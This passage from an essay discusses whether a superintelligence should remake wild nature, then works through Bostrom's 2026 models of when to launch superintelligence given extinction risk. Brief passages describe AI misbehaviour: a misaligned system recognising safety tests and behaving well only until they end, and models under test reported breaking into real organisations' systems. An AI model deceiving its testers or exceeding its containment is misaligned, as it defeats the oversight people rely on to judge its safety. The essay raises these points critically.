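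Kankyoku wants developers to train models on practical decisions of this kind. For example, an AI that buys food for a company should choose eggs from better-treated hens if they cost only a little more. The AI would be given a list of suppliers and prices, not a question about animals, so it would consider how the hens were treated only if it had learned to.

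## Is it right to remake wild nature by human values?

An AI that had learned to care about hens might also care about a fawn that a wolf is about to catch. It might be able to save that fawn, and every fawn after it, by changing the wolves. People could still think it had no right to change them.

A superintelligence could run two different programmes in the same forest. In the first, aircraft drop bait that contains a rabies vaccine, and the foxes that eat it become immune. People already do this in Europe and North America, mainly to protect themselves and their pets. In the second, a gene drive spreads through the wolves until none hunt. The wolves eat cultured meat or plants, as Pearce has proposed, and contraceptives keep the deer from stripping the forest bare. Both programmes would prevent horrible deaths, yet many people who would welcome the vaccine would be appalled by the plan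 for the wolves.

Some people object to remaking wild nature because they think it has a value of its own, or that animals are entitled to run their own lives. Others think it is arrogant to redesign something nobody understands, or that whoever directs the AI would impose one view on everyone else. A superintelligence would weaken some of these objections much more than others.

### Does anyone owe wild animals help?

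In *Helping Animals* (2022), the introduction to her book *Animal Ethics in the Wild*, the philosopher Catia Faria assumes that suffering is bad and that anyone who can prevent something bad ought to do so, as long as this doesn't cause more bad things or put anything of similar or greater importance at risk. She concludes that people should intervene in nature when it is feasible and they expect the overall result to be good. A fox with rabies suffers whether or not a person gave it the disease, so on this view the cause makes no difference.

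Faria's conditions allow these objections. Someone who values wildness or animals' independence can argue that the wolf programme risks something of similar importance. Someone who doubts the AI's understanding can argue that the programme might cause more suffering than it prevents.

Johannsen defends a duty to intervene on different grounds in *Précis of Wild Animal Ethics*. He is a deontologist, meaning he thinks some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Other deontologists have mostly argued against such a duty. They say that it would demand too much of people, that intervening would be paternalistic, or that people lack the special relationship with wild animals that they have with domesticated ones.

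Clare Palmer's *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) argues that what people owe an animal depends on their relationship with it. People who breed a dog make it depend on them, so they have to feed it, but they have not made wild foxes depend on them. In Palmer's view, people must not harm wild animals, but they owe them help mainly when people caused the trouble. A fox poisoned by farm chemicals therefore has a claim to help that a fox with rabies lacks. Critics can reply that a passer-by should pull a drowning child from a pond even if they did not push the child in. Palmer's defenders can answer that people share a society, or at least institutions, with the child but not with the fox.

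Palmer's limit still allows people to help wild animals, and giving them the vaccine could still be kind. But if people don't owe wild animals help, the suffering in nature is a weaker reason to accept the risks of building a superintelligence.

The biologist Kevin Esvelt, who helped to invent CRISPR gene drives, asks in *When Are We Obligated To Edit Wild Creatures?* whether people who gain the power to prevent animal suffering but decline to use it are responsible for that suffering. O'Brien (2021) argues that intervening may also bring further duties, more burdensome than the intervention itself, and that these are duties of justice, which are stricter than duties of kindness. The altered wolves, for example, would depend on the AI that had made them unable to feed themselves, much as a dog depends on its owner, and even Palmer would have reason to say that someone must look after them.

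### The value of wildness

In the winter of 1981–82, pinkeye spread among the bighorn sheep of Yellowstone National Park. Blinded sheep starved or fell to their deaths, and more than half the herd died. The park's staff let the disease run its course, and the philosopher Holmes Rolston later defended them. He thinks wild nature has value beyond the welfare of its animals, in its species and the processes that produced them. Deer are fast and alert because wolves have hunted them for so long. If the hunting stopped, the forest would contain less pain, but it would also lose one of the processes that shaped its animals.

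J. Baird Callicott drew a similar view from the work of the forester Aldo Leopold, who held that an act is right when it tends to preserve the "integrity, stability, and beauty" of a living community. In a 1980 essay, Callicott judged the treatment of individual animals by its effect on that community, though he later softened this position. Eric Katz cares more about a landscape's origin. He argues that people who restore a damaged forest produce an artefact that serves human purposes, however closely it resembles the original. Even if a superintelligence built a forest that no ecologist could tell from a wild one, Katz would still think something had been lost.

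One reply is that nature has no settled condition to preserve. An essay in The New York Review of Books says that modern ecology has refuted the idea of a balance of nature, and that stable ecosystems often stay that way because people intervene. This weakens the argument that nature should be preserved for its stability. It does little to weaken Katz's argument, because Katz values nature's independence from people and could value it in a forest that never stops changing.

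A harder question for Rolston is why the sheep should suffer so that natural selection can continue. If pinkeye blinded people in a remote valley, nobody would let them starve for that reason. Rolston answers that people live in a culture, which has taken them out of wild nature. That explains why natural selection shouldn't guide medicine, but it doesn't make going blind less frightening for a sheep.

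Wildness can still have value that people should weigh against suffering. The rabies vaccine takes away very little wildness, since the foxes go on hunting, breeding and competing as before. The wolf programme would end the relationship that shaped both wolves and deer. So a person can consistently accept the vaccine and reject the wolf programme, but only by giving up the strict view. People who followed that view would have left the foxes to rabies, as the park left its sheep to pinkeye. Anyone who gives it up then has to decide how much suffering preserving the wolves' hunting would justify, and I know of no agreed way to do that.

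### Do wild animals have a right to run their own lives?

In *Zoopolis* (2011), the political theorists Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka compare wild animals to the people of a foreign country, with a right to their territory and their own way of life. Critics object that wolves and deer are hardly a nation. Papadopoulos (2022) notes that lions and owls have no political offices. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns* (2013), Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that sovereignty protects against invasion and displacement, and that animals don't have to earn it by cooperating. Wolves and deer, for example, both lose their habitat if people clear the forest they share.

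Sovereignty allows some help. Donaldson and Kymlicka would let a passer-by distract a predator about to strike, and they support action against a plague threatening to wipe out an ecosystem. They oppose anything that would radically change the conditions animals have evolved to cope with, which include predation and hunger. They would probably allow rabies vaccination in a devastating epidemic, but it is less clear that they would allow it every year against a disease that kills a few foxes.

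Donaldson and Kymlicka argue that ending predation would turn nature into a zoo, because the only way to stop falcons from eating songbirds is to confine them separately. This argument is weaker if a superintelligence could remove wolves' urge to hunt, since they could then roam freely among deer. But Donaldson and Kymlicka also think it wrong to make independent animals dependent, as people did through domestication and selective breeding. This objection applies to wolves that depend on deliveries of cultured meat, but less to wolves that can live on plants.

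Horta (2013), in *Zoopolis, Intervention, and the State of Nature*, argues that Donaldson and Kymlicka's picture of wild life is far too optimistic. Most animals die soon after birth, so he compares their situation to a failed state, with no earlier period of good government to restore. Animals must survive to run their own lives, so sovereignty does not help the thousands of young trout that die for each one that breeds. Horta answers the argument that a life without danger is a poor one by saying that nobody would let children swim among crocodiles, however much the children enjoyed it.

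Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that many of these short-lived animals have little chance of a flourishing life, but they reply that rescuing them would take away the freedom of other animals that do have that chance. They also point out that murder rates in some countries are almost 100 times as high as in others, yet nobody would let Japan take over Honduras to make it safer.

Milburn (2016), in *Nonhuman animals and sovereignty*, develops the comparison with failed states by imagining an island where stoats live by killing rabbits and a country where marauders live by killing farmers. Enough rabbits and farmers survive to sustain both populations, but everyone would think the farmers needed outside help. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this comparison hypocritical, because stoats have to kill, while people kill billions of animals by choice and keep their claim to sovereignty. Milburn answers,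 following the philosopher Bernd Ladwig, that people can learn that they are doing wrong and change, whereas stoats can't. Ladwig (2015), in *Animal Rights*, also criticises the theory's treatment of domesticated animals for departing from the idea that rights protect interests. If Ladwig is right that rights protect interests, a sovereignty that leaves nearly all the young trout to die needs some other defence.

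Horta and Ladwig make it hard to justify leaving those young animals to die out of respect for their independence, but it doesn't follow that a superintelligence would be justified in taking over. Milburn himself opposes widespread intervention, for other reasons. A foreign power that enters a failed state can at least plan to leave once the inhabitants can govern themselves, but an AI that fed the wolves and limited the deer would have to stay permanently. *Wild Animal Protectorates* (Hooley, 2022) proposes treating wild animals as living in something like protected states, partly because the sovereignty model obscures human governments' duty to stop their own citizens from harming the animals.

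### Would it still be arrogant if the AI understood nature?

Altering an ecosystem without being able to foresee the effects that worry Delon and Purves is reckless, however kind the intention, just as it is reckless for a surgeon to operate without knowing anatomy. But surgeons can learn anatomy. If a superintelligence understood the ecosystem well enough, ignorance would no longer be a reason to hold back, just as someone who knew how to stop an epidemic safely would need a reason other than modesty for letting it spread.

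The people who approved the programme would still not understand the forest. They would have to trust the AI, though they could check some of its claims. After a vaccination campaign, they could test foxes' blood for antibodies and count deaths. They couldn't check a forecast of how the forest would look after 300 years without hunting, and a persuasive explanation from the AI would be poor evidence if the AI was mistaken or misaligned. Acting on such a forecast would be arrogant because it would risk the forest on a judgement that nobody could test.

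Some people use the word for an attitude instead of a mistake. They dislike the wish to master everything, and greater knowledge only makes the mastery more complete. Their objection applies more to a plan to redesign every species than to a vet who treats a sick fox for the fox's own sake. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Intervene in Nature to Stop Wild Animal Suffering?* summarises an article in which Horta says that people already intervene in nature constantly, mostly for their own benefit. Someone who accepts roads and farms can't reject the vaccine just because it interferes, though they can still reject the wolf programme for being larger and more permanent than almost anything people have done so far.

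### What people want for wild animals

A plan with good results could still wrong people by overriding their views, which vary greatly with the kind of help. Sleegers, Moss and colleagues surveyed 830 people in the United Kingdom in March 2023 for *Measuring Wild Animal Welfare Attitudes* (2025). The table gives respondents' average support for each intervention on a seven-point scale, with 4 as the midpoint.

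| Intervention | Average support |
|---|---|
| Help in natural disasters | 6.39 |
| Monitor and rescue animals | 6.00 |
| Vaccinate and heal sick animals | 5.65 |
| Provide for basic needs | 5.55 |
| Conduct research | 4.51 |
| Control fertility | 4.02 |
| Genetic manipulation | 2.64 |

Sleegers and colleagues designed the study to test a questionnaire, and about 62 per cent of the people they recruited were women, so these figures are not a reliable measure of British opinion. Even so, the gap between vaccination and genetic manipulation is very large. The researchers didn't ask about altering predators. One of their general statements mentions protecting animals from "predators and disease" together, so the answers don't show what people think about each one separately.

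Participants who cared more about wild animals were more in favour of vaccination and rescue, but no more in favour of fertility control or genetic changes. The popular measures may need contraceptives alongside them, as on the island of deer, and voters might approve the measures but refuse the contraceptives.

Participants tended to agree that wild animals live good lives, with an average rating of 5.05 out of 7, but those who agreed more strongly were slightly more supportive of intervention. Correcting this belief may therefore not change many minds about policy, although advocates often suppose that people oppose intervention because they imagine nature as idyllic.

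Chapron, Epstein and colleagues (2026) surveyed 10,000 people across the European Union for *Europeans support large carnivore recovery while opposing both further population growth*. Support for the recovery of wolves, bears and lynx was strong, but most respondents opposed both further growth in their numbers and hunting, especially of wolves. Without hunting, wolf numbers can stay level only if something else limits them, such as hunger, disease or contraception.

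People who say they want to protect wildlife can want incompatible things. *Out of the Wild*, in The New Atlantis, discusses the Galápagos island of Floreana, where restoring a native tortoise involves killing rats on a huge scale. A conservationist may accept this for the sake of the tortoise, while an animal rights advocate objects that each rat has a right to its life. A welfare advocate would want to know how much the poison hurts and how the surviving animals fare. In *The ethics of the ecology of fear against the nonspeciesist paradigm* (2010), Horta criticises proposals to reintroduce wolves to places such as Scotland, where part of the aim is to make their prey afraid. Many hunters would rather have the deer for themselves, and anglers want rivers full of trout, even if many of the young trout die. An AI told only to respect human values would have to choose whose values to follow.

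### Is an animal's pain a human value?

The phrase "human values" can cover two different reasons for changing wild nature. One is human preference, such as preferring open meadows to scrub for the view. The other is the interests of animals. A deer with a broken leg is in pain whether or not anyone is watching, and that pain is bad for the deer. Someone who treats the pain as a reason to help is responding to an interest the deer already has.

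People have to use their own judgement when animals' interests conflict. A fox saved by the vaccine will go on eating voles. If it eats ten a week for two more years, that is about 1,000 voles, unless another fox would have taken its place and eaten them anyway. Knowing that the fox has an interest in living isn't enough to decide how much the voles should count. No one can ask a deer, either, whether it would prefer two years of freedom among wolves to ten safe years on contraceptives.

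Horta suggests asking what an animal would want if it understood its situation. A stray dog fights its rescuers because it fears them, and would presumably accept their help if it knew what they were doing. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that many captive animals go on resisting after years in human care, so their resistance looks less like a misunderstanding. This evidence is a stronger objection to keeping animals in captivity than to hiding a vaccine in their food.

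What the wolves want doesn't settle whether to use the gene drive on them, because it would change what they want. A wolf born without the urge to hunt wouldn't miss hunting. But most people would think human children had been wronged if someone altered them before birth to be content as servants. Changing wolves is easier to defend because they have no opinion about what kind of animal to be, as far as anyone knows, and because their hunting kills other animals. The deer's interests are a reason for the change, but whether they outweigh the wolves' present nature is contested. Moret's proposal would base that judgement on an AI's estimate of what every sentient being would want, but people would still have to choose the procedure.

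### Decisions that nobody could reverse

Voters can replace a government whose wildlife policy they dislike, but they might be unable to replace a superintelligence that enforced its makers' values permanently. One built in 1800 might have preserved slavery. People today have no good reason to think their own views about animals are final.

Value lock-in is a danger for both supporters and opponents of intervening in nature. An AI with permanent orders to end predation would stop later generations from restoring it, and one with permanent orders to protect wilderness would leave all later prey animals at risk from predators. Opposing lock-in is therefore different from opposing intervention.

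The vaccination programme is easy to reverse. Foxes don't inherit the immunity, so if people stopped dropping bait, the protection would disappear as vaccinated foxes died. Undoing the wolf programme would be much harder. Frozen embryos could preserve the old genes, but young wolves learn to hunt from older ones, and a restored pack would have no experienced hunters. Keeping some unaltered wolves in a large reserve would solve that problem, but those wolves would go on killing the deer there.

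Staged trials could catch many mistakes before they spread. Horta quotes a passage from *Zoopolis* which says that people could begin with small pilot projects if human fallibility were the only objection. He agrees, and thinks that for now people should mostly do research, along with practicable things such as vaccinating and rescuing animals and feeding those that are starving. A trial of the vaccine could compare two similar islands and count voles as well as foxes. A trial with wolves would take much longer. If a wolf generation lasts about four years, watching ten would take 40 years, however intelligent the AI. The results would show whether the deer were healthier and the forest intact, but people who thought hunting was part of the wolves' value could accept every measurement and still object.

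Some philosophers propose a long period of reflection for disagreements of that kind. In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take the time to work out what it values before doing anything irreversible. But if wolves kill 300 deer a year in the forest, a century of reflection means 30,000 deaths that the programme could have prevented. A century is only 0.01 per cent of the time if the decision would shape the forest for a million years, but that doesn't help the deer that die in it. Someone would also have to stop impatient groups from acting first, and keep the AI from steering the discussion it was meant to wait for.

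During that time, people could go ahead with helping wild animals in ways that are easy to reverse and widely supported. A superintelligence could contribute a great deal by developing vaccines for thousands of animal diseases that nobody has much reason to study now. It would have to leave predation alone until people had decided what they wanted, and they might decide to keep wolves as they are. The end of predation is therefore an uncertain benefit of building superintelligence soon, since it might be generations away or never come.

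## How much risk of catastrophe could the benefits justify?

The case for building superintelligence soon rests mostly on medicine, because people alive today could hope to see a cure for cancer or ageing, while ending predation could take generations. But a superintelligence might kill everyone before producing any cures. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) is the fullest attempt so far to calculate how much of this risk would be worth accepting.

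Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a bypass operation for a patient with severe heart disease. The operation might kill the patient at once, but without it they face a small risk of death every day, which adds up. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, but a person can avoid that danger entirely by refusing to play. People are in danger even without superintelligence, since about 170,000 die every day from disease, ageing and other causes.

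Bostrom's working paper takes a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. It leaves out future generations, animals, and the question of who agreed to the risk. He doesn't claim that this view is the whole of ethics, and he leaves the impersonal view, which also counts people who may or may not come to exist, for later work.

### Launching now or never

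In the simplest version of the model, the choice is between launching a superintelligence today and never launching one. The average person alive now has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful superintelligence would permanently restore everyone to the health of a 20-year-old. In rich countries, about 0.07 per cent of healthy people in their early twenties die each year. If that rate never rose with age, people would live about 1,400 more years on average (1 / 0.0007).

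Let x be the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching then gives people an average of (1 − x) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if

**x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 0.97**

So launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97 per cent. But life expectancy is only an average. At a risk of 90 per cent, it is 140 years, more than three times what people have now, but there is a nine in ten chance that everyone dies on the first day.

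The general condition is

**x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)**

Here m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after. When the death rate is constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that rate, so 40 years corresponds to a rate of 2.5 per cent a year. In words, the risk must be less than one minus the ratio of the value of the life people have now to the value of the life they would have if the launch succeeded.

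Smaller benefits justify less risk. If superintelligence gave people 60 years of life instead of 40, the highest justifiable risk of catastrophe would be 33 per cent, or 67 per cent if those years were also twice as good.

### When to stop waiting

People could also delay the launch while researchers make the technology safer. Suppose the risk starts at p0 and falls at a continuous rate r, so that after t years it is p(t) = p0 × e^(−rt). The average number of years that people can expect is then

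**E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p(t))/m1**

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of being alive at the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the years that success would bring.

The best moment comes when a little more waiting costs as much as it gains. Waiting costs lives at the rate m0, and each person who dies early loses an expected (1 − p)/m1 years. In return, people gain the time itself, and the risk falls at the rate r × p, which is worth r × p/m1 years. Setting the cost equal to the gain produces

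**m0(1 − p)/m1 = 1 + r·p/m1, so p = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r)**

The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the level of risk at which they should stop waiting.

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and safety research cuts it by 10 per cent of its current value each year. This corresponds to r = −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. The formula says to launch when the risk reaches (0.025 − 0.0007)/(0.025 + 0.105), which is about 19 per cent. Getting there takes 9.4 years, the same wait that *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists for this case. The equation for E(t) also shows what happens at other dates:

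| Launch | Risk at launch | Share of today's people still alive | Average years they can expect from today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50% | 100% | 700 |
| After 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 |
| After 20 years | 6% | 61% | 813 |
| After 40 years | 0.7% | 37% | 537 |

In the model, waiting 40 years is worse than launching immediately with a 50 per cent risk of extinction, because most of the people counted would die during the wait. Someone who also cared about future generations would prefer to wait.

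The paper's table covers many other combinations, and the formula reproduces those in the main range with one exception. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years for starting risks of both 80 and 95 per cent. That is right for 80 per cent, but the formula gives about 31 years for 95 per cent.

In the model, both very fast and very slow safety research favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50 per cent, the best wait is 3.9 years if the risk halves every year, because the work is soon done. If the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once, because waiting achieves little. Following the model would therefore mean accepting an even chance of extinction when safety research is failing. This result follows from the assumptions, but it is also a good reason to look for a better option than the two in the model.

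### Earlier models of the same choice

Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, considers the survival of humanity as a whole. The danger of waiting is then that some other catastrophe destroys civilisation first, and ordinary deaths don't count. If this background risk is b a year and the risk from superintelligence falls at the rate r, the best time to launch is when the risk from superintelligence reaches b/(b + r). This is almost the same formula, but b is probably far smaller than the rate at which individuals die. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year and the safety progress in the example above, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from superintelligence is just under 1 per cent.

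Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. Spreading safety techniques could make such actors willing to launch a superintelligence, so it might not always reduce the danger to humanity.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones considers an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. A risk of 1 per cent a year for 40 years gives about a one-in-three chance of extinction. According to Bostrom's summary of the results, how long a society should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value, and the society should tolerate far more risk if the AI also lowers death rates. Better health justifies more risk than greater wealth does because a person who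 already has enough to eat gains little from a second dinner but may gain a lot from another decade of life.

### Impatience and caution

The 97 per cent limit treats a year of life in the distant future as equal to this year. Many people care less about distant years, and economists represent this with a discount rate. At 3 per cent a year, 1,400 years of expected life are worth only about 33 years of life today, while 40 years are worth about 18. The limit falls to 44 per cent. Other assumptions move it again:

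| Assumptions about life after a successful launch | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 1,400 years, all counting equally | 97% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% | 44% |
| The same, with life twice as good | 72% |
| The same, with moderate caution about gambles | 61% |

Only the first figure appears in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The others follow from its formulas and match its advice either to launch or never to launch when safety doesn't improve.

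Discounting lengthens the wait in the worked example from 9.4 to 11.3 years. The wait drops to 6.7 years if life after the launch would be twice as good, since impatient people also want the better life sooner, and to 4.1 years if it would be ten times as good. Even if life would be thousands of times better, the wait would still be about 3.6 years, because people would then care almost entirely about reaching that life, and waiting can still improve their chances.

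In the last row, Bostrom accounts for people's caution about risk. He notes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, so he assumes that each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before, using a typical estimate from health economics. The wait is then 8.4 years and the risk at launch is about 21 per cent.

This still implies a high tolerance for risk. Ignoring discounting, a person with 40 years left who valued life this way would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. Many people would refuse, and the health studies can't establish how people feel about gains of a thousand years, because no patient has ever faced that choice.

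### Hurrying to AGI and then pausing

Bostrom expects safety research to advance rapidly once AGI exists, because researchers will no longer be limited to studying weaker systems. They can examine AGI itself under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research. He expects progress to slow as they solve the easier problems.

In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until it arrives. The risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, at 25 per cent a year for another year, and much more slowly after that. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best policy in the model is to pause for 1.3 years after AGI arrives and launch 6.3 years from now, at a risk of about 20 per cent.

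If developers could build AGI sooner, the best course under the model would be to build it immediately and still pause for 1.3 years before launch, a strategy Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The extinction risk at launch would then be about 26 per cent, six percentage points higher than if they launched five years later.

The advice depends on a burst of safety progress once an AGI has been built, and nobody has observed such a burst. An AGI might help researchers make it safe, but it might be much harder to understand than earlier systems. Rushing could also increase the danger by leaving researchers less time to develop the methods they wanted to try on the finished system. The model subtracts the safety work that would have happened in the skipped years, but it doesn't raise the starting risk or weaken the later burst.

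### What safety tests could add

In another version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is. They start by treating seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 per cent as equally likely, and test the system each time safety work has cut its risk by another fifth. The system's chance of failing a test equals its risk at that moment.

By the time of the first test, the average risk across the seven possibilities has fallen from 50 to 40 per cent. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24 per cent, and a failure raises it to about 64 per cent. The developers can launch early after a run of passes and hold back after failures, instead of choosing a launch date in advance.

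Testing can make the launch earlier and riskier as well as later and safer. In one scenario, it delays the launch from an average of 3.9 years to 5.05 and cuts the risk from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the average risk by 1.5 percentage points. Both results are improvements in the model, because developers waste less time on systems that turn out to be fairly safe.

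The tests in the model are crude, and Bostrom says they could rarely distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. The model also assumes that systems don't deceive their testers, which may not hold in reality. A misaligned superintelligence could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. If the most dangerous systems were also the best at passing, a run of passes would be poor evidence of safety. Testing also achieves nothing if the developers launch regardless of the results.

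### How much depends on the 1,400 years?

The figure of 1,400 years looks like the weakest assumption, and Bostrom has said that he chose it somewhat arbitrarily to make a point. It assumes that a superintelligence would end ageing for everyone from the day it launched. In practice, treatments would have to be tested, manufactured and delivered through clinics, so the benefits would arrive more slowly and less equally.

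How long people would live with superintelligence makes little difference to the best time to launch. Amodei's prediction of a 150-year lifespan would give an average person about 115 more years. In the worked example, the best time to launch would then be after 13 years, at a risk of 12.5 per cent, instead of after 9.4 years, at 19 per cent. Replacing 1,400 years with a million would hardly change the original answer. The length matters more when the only choice is now or never, where 115 years would lower the highest acceptable risk from 97 to 65 per cent.

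The death rate before the launch matters more. About 170,000 people die each day, which comes to 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent of the world's 8 billion people. The model uses 2.5 per cent because it converts an average of 40 remaining years of life into the same yearly risk of death for everyone, so a child and a pensioner are equally likely to die next year. This gives the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the first decade, so the model exaggerates the harm of a short delay.

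The formula for the best moment to launch still works when death rates change over time, as long as m0 is the death rate at launch. The death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, so 1 per cent is a reasonable round figure for 10 or 20 years from now. With that rate, the best moment in the example comes after 17 years, when the risk is about 8 per cent. The wait is nearly twice as long as the paper's and the risk is less than half, even though the calculation still counts only existing people.

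The interests of young and old also conflict, which averages hide. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate that the model assumes after a successful launch, so they lose almost nothing by waiting ten years. For an 80-year-old with about eight years left, launching at once is best under the formula even if the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more reason to want an early launch. He argues that a policy giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore favour launching sooner.

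Someone could object that a person who has had 70 good years has already had a full life, so the young should get priority, which would favour a later launch. Bostrom replies that a life seems complete by old age mainly because old age brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

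### Better medicine and other dangers

The argument for hurrying gets weaker if people can live longer without superintelligence. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that ageing will slow by 90 per cent within five years. Waiting 50 years to launch superintelligence would then harm existing people about as much as a wait of less than ten years would now, and the extra decades of safety research could make the delay worthwhile.

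He also tests a case in which AGI has just arrived with a 50 per cent risk and ordinary death rates fall at once to the level he expects from superintelligence. The best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years with a lower discount rate. But he treats such advances only as variations and never estimates how likely they are, although a treatment for ageing developed with narrow AI would change the main result more than most of the paper's adjustments. Someone who thought such a treatment had even a fair chance of arriving within 20 years would have a strong reason to wait.

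Other dangers are a reason to wait less. AI that falls short of superintelligence could help people make biological weapons or start a war, and a long delay would prolong the period of this risk. *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher Leverage?*, a post on the EA Forum, also makes this argument, but calculates that the future has the most value if superintelligence arrives after a medium delay.

Finally, in the models, the worst result of a failed launch is immediate death. Some critics point out that a superintelligence might keep people alive in misery, or obey a few owners who treated everyone else badly. A patient willing to risk death in surgery may still refuse an operation that could leave them in permanent agony. Including such outcomes would lower the acceptable risk, but nobody has a good estimate of how likely they are.

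### Does the paper endorse a 97 per cent risk?

The sharpest criticism of the paper starts from a footnote, according to which the risk x can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch would be expected to kill. A critic in an online discussion proposed a deal that would kill 97 per cent of people for certain and let the other 3 per cent live for 1,400 years. The simple model treats this deal as equivalent to a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies. Most people would find the deal monstrous, even though it leaves some people alive to have children.

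Bostrom answered that the simple model shows only that, under its assumptions, launching raises life expectancy at any risk up to 97 per cent, not that such a risk is acceptable. He developed the later models because the first one leaves out caution and how benefits and harms fall on different people. He added that killing a random part of the population might be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected numbers matched. The deal would also be very unequal, with a few people living for centuries and everyone else dead.

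The critic replied that the later models have the same problem, since they still imply that we should launch at substantial risk. For example, if a 50 per cent risk falls by 5 per cent a year, the timing model implies launching when the risk reaches 32 per cent.

Bostrom is right about what the simple model shows, and the paper says that its analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. The abstract is worded less carefully. It says that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", which is a claim about what people should do as well as about life expectancy. *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution, introduced the paper by quoting the abstract, so its readers saw that claim and the surgery analogy without the later warning about policy.

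The mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that the calculation describes what people want. In *Full Speed Ahead*, he expects that if members of the public were asked what risk of extinction they would accept for these benefits, most would think the question was mad and wouldn't name a percentage. A supporter could say that people misunderstand their own interests. In the surgeon analogy, acting on that view would mean operating on a patient who had refused, and Häggström calls the argument a kind of paternalism.

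### How large is the risk?

The model needs a value for the starting risk, and experts disagree widely about it. Ord puts it at about 10 per cent, Yudkowsky at above 95 per cent, and Dickens somewhere in between.

Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. The researchers know the field, but they have no special training in forecasting, and they answered before the most capable current systems existed. The estimates also cover different events and periods, so they don't directly measure the model's p0.

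In the paper's version of the model, if safety research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year, it is best to launch at once whenever the starting risk is below 19 per cent. By that standard, the median researcher in the survey should favour launching now, and someone who shares Yudkowsky's estimate should favour waiting at least 15 years. With a death rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 8 per cent, which lies between the two survey medians. People who agree on the whole model can still reach opposite conclusions if they estimate the starting risk differently, and nobody knows how to measure that risk.

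The pace of safety research is just as uncertain. Researchers can count how often today's models break rules in tests, but they have no established way to estimate from this how likely a superintelligence would be to kill everyone. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into the systems of real organisations, and both companies paused some of their work while they improved their safeguards. These failures make it harder to assume that a laboratory could safely contain an AGI while studying it, though they don't show how likely extinction is.

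### An extra year or two

In September 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which argues for slowing the development of the most capable AI systems and asks for "an extra year or two". He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own.

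This delay is close in length to the 1.3-year pause that is often optimal in Bostrom's model, but Amodei wants to slow down before AGI is reached, while in the model developers do better to reach AGI quickly and use the extra time once they have it. The two proposals are nearly the same if AGI is very close. If it is still five years away, an early slowdown would, according to the model, waste time that could do more good later.

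Whether a two-year delay benefits people alive today depends on small differences in the death rate and the pace of safety research. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent and safety research cuts it by a tenth each year, to 8.1 per cent after two years. At the real death rate, about 1.5 per cent of people die in the meantime, and a person's chance of surviving both the wait and the launch rises from 90 to 90.5 per cent. At the model's death rate, nearly 5 per cent die, and the chance falls to about 87 per cent. The delay looks better if developers use it to speed up safety research, and worse if they just wait.

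Bostrom warns that an early or badly designed pause could push development into secret military projects or less careful countries. Computer chips could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advanced in a sudden and more dangerous leap once it ended. He finds it less risky for the leading developer to slow down alone and use up its lead, but notes that any such lead is only a few months. A developer that stopped for 1.3 years would probably see a rival launch first. The late pause his model favours would therefore need much the same cooperation between companies and governments that Amodei is asking for, and they would have to arrange it before AGI arrived.

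## Whose interests does the risk calculation leave out?

Bostrom's 2026 model adds up the years that people alive today can expect to live. It leaves out animals and people who haven't been born, treats death as the worst possible result, and doesn't require anyone to agree to the risk. Changing any of these choices can lead to a very different answer about when, or whether, to launch a superintelligence.

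### People who have not been born

Bostrom built much of his reputation on counting people who might live in the distant future. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he imagined humanity settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each star supported 10 billion people, about 10^23 people could live there every century, so more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for each second of delay. If people could also live as software on giant computers around the stars, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

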